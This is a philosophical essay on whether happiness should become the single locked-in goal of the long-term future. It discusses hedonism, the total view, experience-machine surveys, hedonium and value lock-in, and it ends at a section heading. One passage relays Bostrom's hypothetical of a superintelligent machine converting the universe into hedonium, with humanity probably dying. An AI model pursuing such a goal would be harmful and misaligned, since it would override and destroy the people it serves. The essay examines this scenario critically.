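# Making happiness the single permanent goal of the long-term future: is it desirable, and is it feasible?

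## The proposal and the argument behind it

Some philosophers and futurists hold that the best long-term future is the one with the most happiness, and a few conclude that civilisation should aim only at that. The idea grows out of utilitarianism, a family of moral theories according to which people should improve everyone's well-being as much as they can. For most of its history, the idea was about laws and reforms. It became stranger once writers began to ask what a civilisation could do with engineered minds and the resources of other stars.

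Two imagined futures make the proposal concrete. In the first, a civilisation has turned a galaxy into matter that feels bliss and does nothing else. This future contains no friendships, projects or thoughts, and perhaps no one in the ordinary sense, only enormously intense pleasure for as long as the energy lasts. In the second, people live varied, free and happy lives. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a version of this second future called common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people at any one time live on Earth or beyond it, as they like, and are free to do almost anything that harms no one else. They have many cultures to choose from, and science continues. They bargain instead of going to war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals suffer very little.

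Most people would readily choose the second future. Even the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce (2019), who takes the blissful galaxy seriously in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, grants that it appeals to almost no one. But a classical utilitarian may have to prefer the blissful galaxy. Classical utilitarianism is the view that people should bring about the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, whoever feels it, and common-sense utopia does badly on that measure. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, the researcher Carl Shulman (2012) pointed out that the Sun's output exceeds the energy that goes into life on Earth by several orders of magnitude, and exceeds what animal nervous systems use by even more. Everything that humans and animals feel on a few planets would be tiny compared with the pleasure in a galaxy devoted to producing it.

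That comparison seems a little unfair, since a galaxy is bigger than a hundred billion people. But a human life uses a lot of matter and energy for things other than feeling good, and a simpler arrangement of the same matter could presumably yield more pleasure. Shulman calls the arrangement that yields the most pleasure hedonium. If hedonium is possible, the classical utilitarian's preference stays the same even when the free civilisation also fills a galaxy.

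### What makes a life go well

The disagreement over the two futures reflects an older one about well-being. In philosophy, well-being means whatever is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful for getting something else, as money is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the now standard division of theories into three families.

Hedonism, as a theory of well-being, is the view that a life goes well only to the extent that its conscious experiences feel good rather than bad. On this view, a quiet afternoon of reading counts for as much as a party if the person enjoys it as much.

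On preference-satisfaction theories (or desire theories), a life goes well when the person actually gets what they want. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that the feeling of having a desire satisfied doesn't matter, and that someone who falsely believes their desire has come true gains nothing by this standard.

According to objective list theories, some things can improve a life even if they are neither pleasant nor desired. The Happier Lives Institute gives success, friendship, knowledge, virtuous behaviour and health as the usual items. Pleasure can also be on the list, but not as the only item.

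Suppose a novelist dies believing that her only book was a failure, and the book becomes a classic the following year. A hedonist would say that this makes no difference to how well her life went, because it changed none of her experiences. If she wanted readers, many preference theories imply that her life went better than she knew. A list theorist who counts achievement can agree, whether or not she wanted readers.

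Cases like hers are rare enough that the choice of theory hardly matters for most practical purposes. Someone who wants to help a poor family will think of money, schooling and medicine whichever theory is true, since these help people to feel better, to get what they want and to acquire the goods on the list. The goods on the list also mostly feel good to have. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this agreement between the theories a contingent fact about the present world, which seems right. It depends on enjoyment, desire and the listed goods occurring together in human life. People enjoy friendship, want it and, if the list theorist is correct, are better off for having it, and no reformer has ever been able to provide one of these without the others.

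A civilisation that could design minds from scratch could separate happiness from satisfied desires and from the other things people value. It could make a being that is in bliss but knows nothing and loves nobody. It could make one that feels almost nothing, but whose only desire, that a certain counter keep ticking, is always satisfied. Or it could make beings who understand and achieve a great deal but don't much enjoy it. Each of these would be close to ideal on one theory of wellbeing and close to worthless on another. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if an objective list theory is true, a future full of "happiness machines" would lose almost everything worth having. A future of striving, art and friendship, on the other hand, would waste resources that could have supported far more happiness if hedonism is true.

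### From single lives to the whole future

The argument for converting galaxies comes from utilitarianism, not from hedonism alone. A person could accept hedonism and care only about his own pleasure, or think that morality forbids certain acts however much pleasure they cause. The textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* breaks utilitarianism into four elements. Consequentialism is the claim that the rightness of an act depends on its results, and welfarism is the claim that the only results that matter in themselves are changes in well-being. Impartiality gives everyone's well-being the same weight, and aggregationism allows everyone's well-being to be added up. Classical utilitarianism adds hedonism and the total view of population.

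The total view is the less familiar of the two, and it does at least as much of the work. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the lifetime well-being of everyone who ever lives, the value of the outcome is their plain sum:

*W* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

For a classical utilitarian, each *w* is a balance of pleasure over suffering. The sum can grow by making people better off or by adding more people whose lives are good. Ten billion people at a level of 80 give a total of 800 billion, while a thousand billion beings at a level of 1 give 1,000 billion, so the second world is better on the total view.

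Other views of population give different answers. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some positive threshold, and subtracts value if it falls short. If the threshold is 2, the smaller population scores 780 billion and the larger one minus 1,000 billion. On variable-value views, the average matters as well as the total. The total view is what makes an empty star system a missed opportunity, because happy beings could have lived there. This does not depend on pleasure being the only good. Someone who combined the total view with an objective list would also want to fill the galaxy, but with beings who have knowledge and friendships rather than with hedonium.

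Negative utilitarians also care about how experience feels, but they hold that reducing suffering is the only moral aim, or the one that overrides the rest. Pearce, who holds this view, defended it in a conversation published in Raal's *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (2025). He imagined a genie offering him super-exponential growth in his own pleasure in return for exponential growth in someone else's suffering. A classical utilitarian must accept, because the pleasure would exceed the suffering. Pearce finds the trade obscene and would refuse it.

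Pearce's own position also has troubling implications, which he acknowledges. He would press an off-switch for all suffering, even though it would end everything else as well. A harder case is a blissful civilisation in which the only suffering to come is a single pinprick. Strict negative utilitarianism appears to imply that we should painlessly destroy that civilisation. Pearce answers that people would dread such a policy, that their dread would be worse than the pinprick, and that we should therefore let the pinprick happen. But an unexpected and painless end would cause no dread, and Pearce concedes that his reply needs more work.

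Classical and negative utilitarians mostly agree in practice today. Raal observes that Peter Singer, probably the best-known living classical utilitarian, has spent his career on global poverty and factory farming because that is where the largest gains are. Like the agreement between theories of well-being, this agreement depends on circumstances. Once civilisation has phased out the biology of suffering, a negative utilitarian would have nothing left to do, while a classical utilitarian would still want to convert the universe to happiness. The two would agree again in a case raised by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. If every sentient life, honestly assessed, held more suffering than pleasure, the highest achievable total would be zero, and the classical utilitarian would also have to work for a world without sentient life.

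### How the idea developed

The early utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick were all classical utilitarians in the sense just given, and they had institutions in mind. In the section *Classical utilitarianism* of *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls chose Sidgwick's statement of the doctrine to argue against, as perhaps the clearest, and summarised it as a claim about how a society should arrange its major institutions. Pearce remarks that the early utilitarians' ethic was one for legislators, and that its stranger implications were not apparent until people could imagine mature biotechnology.

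In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would abolish suffering in all sentient life. "Gradients of bliss", meaning better and worse feelings that are all pleasant, would serve the functions that pain serves now. Pearce mentioned but set aside a life of undirected, all-consuming ecstasy, and his moral case was negative utilitarian, so it is a mistake to group the manifesto with the blissful galaxy, as people often do.

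The word "utilitronium" was in use by June 2010, when a contributor started a page for it on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The contributor's reason was that commenters on the forum used the concept and outsiders could not easily look it up (LessWrong, 2010). Utilitronium means matter optimised for whatever one takes to be valuable, so for a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, it is paperclips. Pearce uses the word for matter optimised for bliss. A "utilitronium shockwave" is the conversion of everything within reach into such matter, spreading outwards at close to the speed of light. Shulman's essay of March 2012 added the narrower term "hedonium" for matter that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for matter that produces the most pain.

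Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) then described something that could carry out the idea, a machine far more intelligent than any human. Bostrom was considering whether to instruct such a machine to do whatever is morally right. If that turned out to mean maximising pleasure over suffering, the machine might convert the accessible universe into hedonium. Everyone would probably die, because running human brains is not the most efficient way to make pleasure. In the passages that Häggström reproduces, Bostrom says he would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and give up the rest.

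Few of the people who developed this idea recommend it as it stands. Shulman worked out the numbers for a view he did not say he held. Pearce calls the shockwave apocalyptic, although he told Raal that he would choose it over a universe without life. According to the LessWrong entry on hedonium, some readers welcome the prospect, while others argue that if pursuing happiness leads there, happiness cannot be all that matters. Much of the writing on the subject is by people making this second argument, and the proposal's strength is easy to underrate because its critics have usually been the ones to state it.

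### What it would mean to fix a goal

A value target is the description of a good future that a civilisation, or the systems acting for it, tries to bring about. A civilisation can have a target and later change it, but the proposal would make one target, happiness, permanent. Making a target permanent is usually called lock-in.

The best available definition of lock-in comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, and William MacAskill adopts it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Some feature of civilisation locks in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities that still have a non-trivial probability. This is deliberately looser than the word suggests, because society doesn't have to be frozen in place.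 "Global value lock-in" applies this definition to values. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values from outside it.

The definition concerns what a well-informed observer could predict. Suppose that ten rival value systems each have a one-in-ten chance of guiding the powerful a million years from now, and that after some event only two still have a real chance. That event is a lock-in, although nobody yet knows which of the two will win. Society can keep changing after a lock-in. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligent machines arrive. The winner's form of government might change dramatically afterwards, but the outcome could still shape everything that follows.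 A lock-in can also occur when the people in charge are able to change course but never do. MacAskill admits that words like "notable" leave no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary historical influence.

A civilisation with happiness as its one permanent goal would be an extreme case, in which only one value survives. It could still redesign minds and revise its theory of what pleasure physically is, but it would no longer ask whether anything else matters.

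### The argument in five premises

Nobody in this literature sets out the full case for such a civilisation in one place, but its parts fit together as follows.

1. Only pleasure is good in itself.
2. Value adds up across beings and places, without limit.
3. So the best future turns nearly all resources into the most efficient pleasure.
4. Such a goal can be specified precisely enough to pursue, and preserved.
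5. Fixing the goal is better than leaving the question open.

If all five are true, civilisation should make happiness its permanent aim as soon as it can. An objective list theorist will reject the argument at the start by denying that pleasure is the only good. Someone with a variable-value view of population will object to simply adding up happiness, because on that view the average counts as well as the total. A negative utilitarian can accept that pleasure is a good but deny that any amount of it outweighs suffering.

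The step to premise 3 also requires that the most resource-efficient way to produce pleasure look nothing like a human life, which does not follow from the first two premises. If the most intense pleasures required friends, memories and projects, the same principles would lead to something much closer to a common-sense utopia, only on a larger scale.

Premise 4 is a claim about engineering and institutions, so someone could accept it and still loathe the goal. Premise 5 is also independent, because someone could believe that hedonium would be the best possible use of a galaxy and still not want to commit civilisation to it. Someone who is 70% confident in hedonism thinks there is a 30% chance that she is wrong, and because theories of well-being diverge, being wrong could mean losing nearly all the value of the future. Even someone with no doubts about hedonism might doubt that anyone yet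 knows which states of matter feel best, or might think that this is the wrong time to commit. Pearce writes that for the foreseeable future even strict classical utilitarians must work for intelligent, responsive well-being, because undifferentiated bliss cannot look after itself or anything else. Premise 5 is not specific to hedonists, since someone who thinks that knowledge and friendship are what matter could want to make those the permanent goal, and would need an equally good reason for closing the question.

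## Is pleasure the only thing good in itself?

The argument's first premise is that nothing except pleasure makes the world better and nothing except pain makes it worse. This is stronger than hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure makes a life better for the person living it. Someone can accept that view and still think that a forest or a fair trial has some value of its own. Using whole galaxies to produce pleasure makes sense only on the stronger view.

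Most people find it hard to believe hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Perhaps the most interesting modern defence is *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024), in which the philosopher Neil Sinhababu agrees that the view is counterintuitive. He thinks this hardly matters, because moral intuitions are such poor evidence.

### What introspection can show

The argument starts out as a case for giving up on morality altogether. Slightly condensed, it goes like this:

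1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is wrong.
2. People disagree very widely about basic moral questions.
3. So moral error is widespread.
4. Where error about a topic is widespread, people should keep only the beliefs that come from reliable processes.
5. No process that produces moral beliefs is reliable.
6. So people should give up all their moral beliefs.

Sinhababu illustrates the depth of moral disagreement with the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats the killings as a minor event on the way to a happy ending. Moral disagreements between cultures can't simply be put down to different beliefs about facts, because the factual beliefs often follow from the moral ones. People who already think that men should rule women, for example, will readily believe that women are less rational.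 Other people's moral errors also give a person reason to expect errors of his own, rather than hope he is one of the few who got morality right. In the same way, someone who has never seen his own appendix has good reason to think he has one, because other people do.

Sinhababu then makes one exception to step 5. Phenomenal introspection means attending to an experience to tell what it is like, and people are generally good at it. Someone looking at a lemon can tell that her experience of yellow is bright, and he argues that someone attending to a pleasure can likewise tell that it is good. Exactly the same experience would also be good if someone else had it, so the argument supports a concern for everyone's pleasure. In a shorter essay, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he compares this to Galileo turning his telescope on Jupiter. The telescope had proved reliable for distant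 things on Earth, which was a reason to trust what it showed of Jupiter's moons.

The same exception gives hedonists an answer to evolutionary debunking. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce have argued that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs to help our ancestors reproduce, and that it would be a coincidence if those beliefs were also true. One worry is that selection also gave us our love of pleasure and hatred of pain. Sinhababu replies that belief in pleasure's goodness is a by-product of introspection, and that selection favoured accurate introspection because creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed bad beliefs about their surroundings and died.

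If the argument works, it is powerful, because it rules out friendship, knowledge and justice as goods in themselves without a separate case against each. But it assumes that there are objective moral facts. Someone who thinks that moral claims express attitudes can reject step 1, and Sinhababu sets that view aside without arguing against it at length.

Introspection is the more doubtful part. Everyone agrees that pleasure feels good, but the argument works only if the feeling also has moral value, meaning that anyone has a reason to bring it about. Reporting that yellow looks bright involves no claim about moral value, so introspection's good record with colours and sounds may not extend to this case. Carlsmith (2022) gives two versions of the problem in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*. If the value of pleasure is something over and above the feeling, it is hard to see how attending to the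 feeling could detect it. If goodness simply is pleasure, being directly acquainted with pleasure still doesn't establish that the two are the same thing.

Sinhababu holds that pleasure and moral value are the same thing, as water and H₂O are, but he accepts that this alone doesn't guarantee that introspection will find moral value. He therefore adds a theory of moral feelings, though he leaves its defence for another time. On this theory, hope and delight represent events as good by sharing a pleasant character with them, much as empathy represents a friend's sadness by being sad. In the shorter essay, Sinhababu uses a similar idea in a second argument. He holds that something is good if all possible moral perceivers should be pleased by it, and that they should be pleased by it if their pleasure would represent it accurately. He argues that pleasure itself is the only thing that pleasure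 could represent accurately for everyone, whatever their culture or upbringing. But feelings don't seem to need to resemble what they represent in order to be accurate. Fear of a crumbling cliff is accurate when the cliff is dangerous, even though the cliff has no feeling for the fear to resemble.

### Goods that nobody enjoys

A simpler argument for hedonism, which needs no theory of knowledge, is to consider what is left of any item on an objective list of goods once all the enjoyment is removed. Two friends might meet every week for forty years out of loyalty, without either of them ever enjoying it. A scholar might master the tax records of Byzantium without the work giving any satisfaction to her or her readers. Most of what seemed attractive about friendship and knowledge is then gone, and a hedonist will say that the attraction was the enjoyment.

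I think this supports hedonism, but it also fits the view that other goods add value to a life only if it contains enjoyment. Suppose that the value of a life is *p* × (1 + *g*), where *p* is the pleasure in it and *g* is the amount of other goods. A life with *g* = 5 and no pleasure is worth nothing, as the examples suggest. A life with *p* = 10 and no other goods is worth 10, so the simple pleasures of a baby or a dog still count. A life with *p* = 10 and *g* = 5 is worth 60. Both this view and hedonism imply that a life without enjoyment is worth nothing, so removing the enjoyment can't show which view is correct. A better test would keep the pleasure and remove the other goods, which is roughly what Robert Nozick did in the 1970s.

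### The experience machine

Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and revised it in *The Examined Life* (1989). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* favours the later version, in which the choice is permanent. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer a machine that can give a person any experiences she likes, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her back. She will not remember plugging in. Everyone else has the same offer, so nobody needs her to stay behind. Nozick asks whether she should accept.

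Philosophers have often treated the answer as a refutation of hedonism, though a majority's preference proves nothing by itself. Most people value wealth, and it doesn't follow that wealth is good in itself. The best version of the argument is therefore an inference to the best explanation:

1. If hedonism is true, life in the machine is better for a person than a real life with less pleasure.
2. Even when they ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
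3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them in itself.
4. The best explanation of reality mattering to so many people is that it really is good in itself.
5. So hedonism is false.

Steps 2 and 3 follow a formulation by Weijers and Nicholls (2018), who reject both of them.

Matthew Silverstein challenged step 3 in 2000, arguing that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, so that even the wish to stay in reality comes from wanting pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this needs a strong psychological theory, and that people who knowingly turn down more pleasure look like counterexamples. Silverstein could appeal to unconscious motives, but he would need evidence for them. A weaker version is more plausible, in which some people may refuse the machine because the moment of plugging in sounds horrible, just as people put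 off going to the dentist although they know they will be better off for it.

### What the experiments found

Dan Weijers asked first-year students in two marketing and two philosophy classes about the machine, giving each student one of seven scenarios. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he reports that 66 of the 79 who read Nozick's own scenario, or 84%, preferred reality, as Nozick expected. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who chose reality gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as the worry that the machine would break down.

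Weijers thinks that much of the remaining reluctance to enter Nozick's machine is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) illustrates this with a study in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About half should have preferred the other gift, but only about 10% swapped. People offered the machine also have to give up something familiar, their whole life.

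Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the case. He told undergraduates to imagine learning from a stranger that their life so far had been a computer program, and asked whether they would like to be unplugged. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education's account of the 2010 study, 54% chose reality when they were told nothing about their real life, 13% when it was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. He still defends that conclusion in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), but adds risk aversion to the explanation.

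Writers sometimes quote only the 13%, which makes the reversal look much larger than it was. Few people would leave a pleasant life for prison, even if they valued reality a great deal. The version with no details is the better comparison, and there a slim majority chose to give up the only life they knew for an unknown one because it was real. If status quo bias fully explained the answers, nearly everyone should have stayed. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because each version had only 24 respondents and De Brigard never gave Nozick's original scenario to the same group. In 2011, Basil Smith pointed out that leaving the machine in De Brigard's story means losing everyone you know, so people may have stayed to keep their relationships. Smith's own survey, of a wider range of people in two countries, still gave results fairly close to De Brigard's.

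Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. In his scenario, a stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, switching without noticing. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now pick one for good, and students were asked which choice would be best for him, ignoring everyone else. About 55% of the 77 students chose the machine. Weijers's slide deck *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) breaks down the 40-point difference between this result and the one for Nozick's scenario. Tidying up irrelevant details accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and giving Boris an evenly divided past for the other 12. Choosing for a stranger probably reduces status quo bias too, so the bias could account for as much as 24 of the 40 points.

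The 55% aren't necessarily all hedonists. As Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, someone can value reality and still think that enough extra pleasure outweighs it. Suppose Boris would get 90 units of pleasure in the machine, and 50 units of pleasure plus 20 units' worth of contact with reality outside it. The machine life would be better, by 90 to 70, even though reality counts for something. De Brigard's figures fit this explanation well, since far more people chose reality when it meant Monaco than when it meant prison. Hedonism also can't easily explain why 45% of Weijers's students told Boris to take the much less enjoyable life.

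Rowland therefore made Boris equally happy in both lives and asked 81 people recruited online which life he should choose. Seventy-three of them, about 90%, said reality. But the survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would want to say. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 mentioned in their explanation that the choice made no difference, and that most said reality matters in itself.

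A deeper problem with comparing equally pleasant lives is that nobody should be completely certain of hedonism, so even a small chance that reality matters is enough to decide the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the freebie problem. Someone 99% confident in hedonism would give the same answer as someone who thinks it absurd. Judging by their explanations, Rowland's respondents don't sound like near-certain hedonists, but the size of the majority is weak evidence of how much they value reality. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also suspect that moral judgments influence these comparisons. A real novelist or scientist contributes something to the world, so people may admire the real life more and mistake this for its being better for the person who lives it.

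In later work, Weijers tested how relationships affect people's willingness to enter an experience machine. He asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in one, judging only by what was best for themselves, and 42% said yes. He then told a different group of 101 that all their family and friends had already plugged in to machines of their own, and 68% said yes. Weijers takes this to show that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. The result is consistent with hedonism, since a life without family or friends is likely to be miserable. But it also fits the view that people want their actual family rather than a perfect copy. The machine offered enhanced versions of family and friends in both scenarios, and most respondents declined it when the real people were still outside.

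Small changes to the story also affect how many people choose pleasure. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, and the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. But the pill doesn't change how a person perceives the world, so it tests whether feelings have to suit the situation more than whether life has to be real.

The study closest to the blissful galaxy is a 2021 survey by Kimberley Inglis at a Chinese university. She described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant high, something like heroin, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of respondents thought this was a good future that we should try to reach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that respondents may have pictured the bliss as boring or disgusting, contrary to what was stipulated, and that a question about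 everyone's future invites moral judgements as well as judgements about well-being. The second worry matters less here than it would for a theory of well-being, because the proposal to make happiness the single permanent goal is itself a moral one.

The experience machine no longer looks like a decisive argument against hedonism. It still provides some evidence that most people care about more than how their lives feel, since status quo bias explains only part of their responses. How much this should trouble a hedonist depends on whether intuitions are evidence at all. Someone who accepts Sinhababu's argument from disagreement would dismiss the result even if the surveys had no flaws.

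### Mistaking variety for happiness

Defenders of hedonium have another explanation for its lack of appeal that doesn't require belief in objective moral facts. They claim that we already want hedonium but fail to recognise it. Imagine someone who has only ever seen one-dollar bills. Offered a tall pile of ones or a short pile of hundreds, he takes the tall pile, because in his experience the size of a pile has always matched its value. Defenders call this mistake value conflation, which means prizing a familiar sign of value over the value itself.

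Variety may seem good in itself only because it is usually a sign of pleasure. Compare ten seconds on a beach with five seconds on the beach followed by five at a waterfall, where every second is equally enjoyable. Many people would prefer the second option, probably because they imagine the extra enjoyment that a change of scene brings, which the example has already counted. Being human might be another sign of pleasure that we mistake for a good in itself. If our descendants slowly evolved into a different species that was just as conscious, we would still care about how they felt. Defenders of the view that only pleasure is good in itself conclude that a life spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss is better than an ordinary good life, because it contains the fulfilment that ordinary lives only aim at. On their view, it should not matter whether the being is human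 or what its surroundings are.

The point about double counting is a good one. People find it hard to imagine bliss that never fades, and some of the resistance to hedonium must come from picturing boredom. But similar reasoning could run in the opposite direction. Pleasure has usually accompanied friendship, success and good health, so perhaps we value it as a sign of them, rather than valuing them as signs of pleasure. We can't tell which from the examples alone.

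A more formal version of the argument starts from the premise that people prefer one scenario to another because of some difference between them. It adds that a complete description of the conscious experiences in a scenario is a complete description of the scenario. It concludes that nothing outside those experiences can affect how good the scenario is, and that its value must be the sum of the values of its moments.

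The second step assumes what Nozick's opponents and defenders disagree about. In Crisp's version of the machine, two lives feel exactly alike but only one is real, and many people think a description of the experiences leaves something out. The last step fails even if we grant the rest. Suppose the ten years of one life have values of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and another life has the same years in reverse. Both add up to 55. Someone who prefers the life that improves is responding to the order of the experiences, and doesn't have to appeal to anything outside them. The same holds for variety, and for whether a later experience builds on an earlier one. The value of a life could therefore depend only on its experiences without being the sum of their separate values.

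It is also hard to see what could count against the argument. If someone thinks carefully about the blank wall and still prefers the ordinary life, the defender can always say she is still confused. But the claim was supposed to be about what she wants, so her considered refusal should carry some weight.

### Pleasure without lives

The objection to the whole proposal that worries me most comes from people who quite like utilitarianism. They think it gives good advice today only because more pleasure has nearly always meant happier lives. They expect pleasure to become a poor proxy for what they care about once people can produce it directly.

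Suppose the intense pleasure that takes the fewest resources to produce is the moment when someone hears "yes" to a marriage proposal. A civilisation maximising pleasure would simulate that moment again and again, with no reason to simulate the courtship before it or the marriage after it. Even if minds with whole lives turned out to be efficient, they might have to live alone, since representing other minds takes more computation than representing only trees and rocks. Or the most efficient pleasure might be a butterfly's enjoyment of a single sip of nectar, copied across the galaxy. Maximising pleasure therefore need not produce the trillions of happy citizens that some people imagine in a utilitarian future.

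A hedonist could answer that this is all speculation about engineering, and that pleasure may turn out to need something like a human life. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection. If someone would reject the butterfly galaxy if it were possible, then pleasure isn't what she fundamentally cares about, whatever the facts about consciousness. She is like an economist who wants to maximise national income but admits he would stop if income no longer made anyone better off. He cares about people being better off, and uses income to measure it.

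Another answer is to count only pleasure that belongs to a life. This excludes the butterflies, but the hedonist then has to explain why lives matter. If they matter because people form attachments and carry out projects, she has accepted that other things are good in themselves. If they matter because pleasure is valuable only when it is good *for* someone, she can remain a hedonist about well-being, but she has given up the idea that pleasure has value wherever it occurs. She would also need to say how developed a subject must be to count as someone, without excluding the simpler animals whose suffering utilitarians have done much to publicize.

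The remaining option, and the consistent one, is to accept the butterfly galaxy. This is a serious reply, because our reactions to butterfly galaxies come from the same faculties that once approved of slavery, and nobody has experienced the bliss in question. Utilitarians have often been right to follow their theory against common sense, but in those cases maximising pleasure meant treating individuals better, so that record doesn't extend to a galaxy without individuals.

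### How confident could a hedonist be?

Philosophers' consensus against hedonism deserves some weight, but not very much, because it grew out of judgements about the experience machine that may not be much more reliable than other people's. Weijers listed twenty-eight authors who had written that the machine refutes hedonism or theories like it. But when Guido Löhr tested philosophers in 2018, their answers across different versions of the machine were only slightly more consistent than laypeople's. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople misread or resisted the scenario in some way, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

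The arguments put a rough ceiling on the probability that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Sinhababu's is the strongest, and its conclusion is more modest than premise 1, because he proposes that we doubt the existence of other goods rather than deny it. Suppose he is right that only pleasure has good evidence behind it, and that five other candidates, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement, autonomy and beauty, each have an independent 10% chance of being good in themselves. The chance that pleasure is the only good would then be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The candidates' chances are probably correlated to some extent, which raises the figure, perhaps to about 80%.

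That figure assumes the argument succeeds, which requires at least three things to be true: there are objective moral facts, introspection reveals moral value and not merely pleasantness, and no other source of moral belief can be reliable. Someone who gives each of these a 70% chance, given the ones before it, should think the argument has about a 34% chance of succeeding. If she also thinks hedonism has a 15% chance of being true if the argument fails, her overall confidence in hedonism should be about 37%. If she instead gives each condition a 50% chance, and hedonism a 10% chance if the argument fails, it should be about 19%.

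These inputs are guesses, and a committed hedonist will want higher ones. But to reach the 70% confidence imagined earlier, she would need to be about 95% sure of each hurdle while keeping the other numbers at their more generous values. I don't think the arguments support that. A credence between 10% and 40% seems reasonable, which is high enough to take hedonism seriously but well below what most people would want before committing a galaxy to it.

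## Hedonium: the most pleasure from each unit of resource

Even if pleasure is the only thing good in itself, as hedonists believe, whether a galaxy of bliss would be better than a hundred billion happy people depends on how pleasure in one place combines with pleasure in another. According to premise 2, it adds up without limit. This is supposed to lead to premise 3, that in the best future nearly all resources are used to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible.

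### One arrangement, repeated

On a linear view, the value that a civilisation can achieve grows in proportion to the resources it uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that such views are also separable at large scales. We can divide the future into parcels of matter, energy and time, value each parcel without looking at the rest, and add up the results. If parcel *i* uses *r*ᵢ units of resource and yields *e*ᵢ units of value for each of them, the value of the future is

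*V* = *r*₁*e*₁ + *r*₂*e*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*e*ₙ

If resources are fixed, the only way to maximise this sum is to use the highest-yielding arrangement everywhere. Suppose a civilisation owns a hundred star systems, the best arrangement yields 10 units of value per system, and a free and happy society yields 3. Using the best arrangement throughout gives 1,000 units. Setting aside twenty systems for free and happy societies gives 860. The benefits of those societies can't offset the loss of 140, because the 3 units per system already include everything good about them.

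A hedonist gets hedonium from this derivation because she measures the yield in pleasure minus pain. The derivation doesn't specify the size of a parcel. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the best arrangement could be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. With a planet, the repeated pattern could include a whole society. There may also be no best arrangement. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why advanced alien civilisations might be lying dormant, raises the unanswered question of whether physics limits how much value a kilogram of matter could embody.

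On a linear view, value grows in proportion to scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, assuming that the other galaxies would not otherwise go to very good use. Achieving half the value of that future would take ten billion galaxies.

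Filling the galaxies with happy people probably wouldn't be enough either. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that value per unit of resource is fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses of resources are far better than almost all the others. The best human experiences already seem to stand out in this way. In a survey they cite (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023), over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years. Both were probably exaggerating, but they had very similar brains, and engineered minds could differ from each other much more.

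A few arrangements could also be worth far more than most because value may be the product of several qualities. If five independent qualities each get a random score between 0 and 1, their average product is about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand reach about 0.48. Even someone who doubts all this should take it seriously. If she gives a 90% chance that the best use of a star is 10 times as good as a typical one, and a 10% chance that it is 10,000 times as good, the expected ratio is 1,009.

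### The utilitronium shockwave

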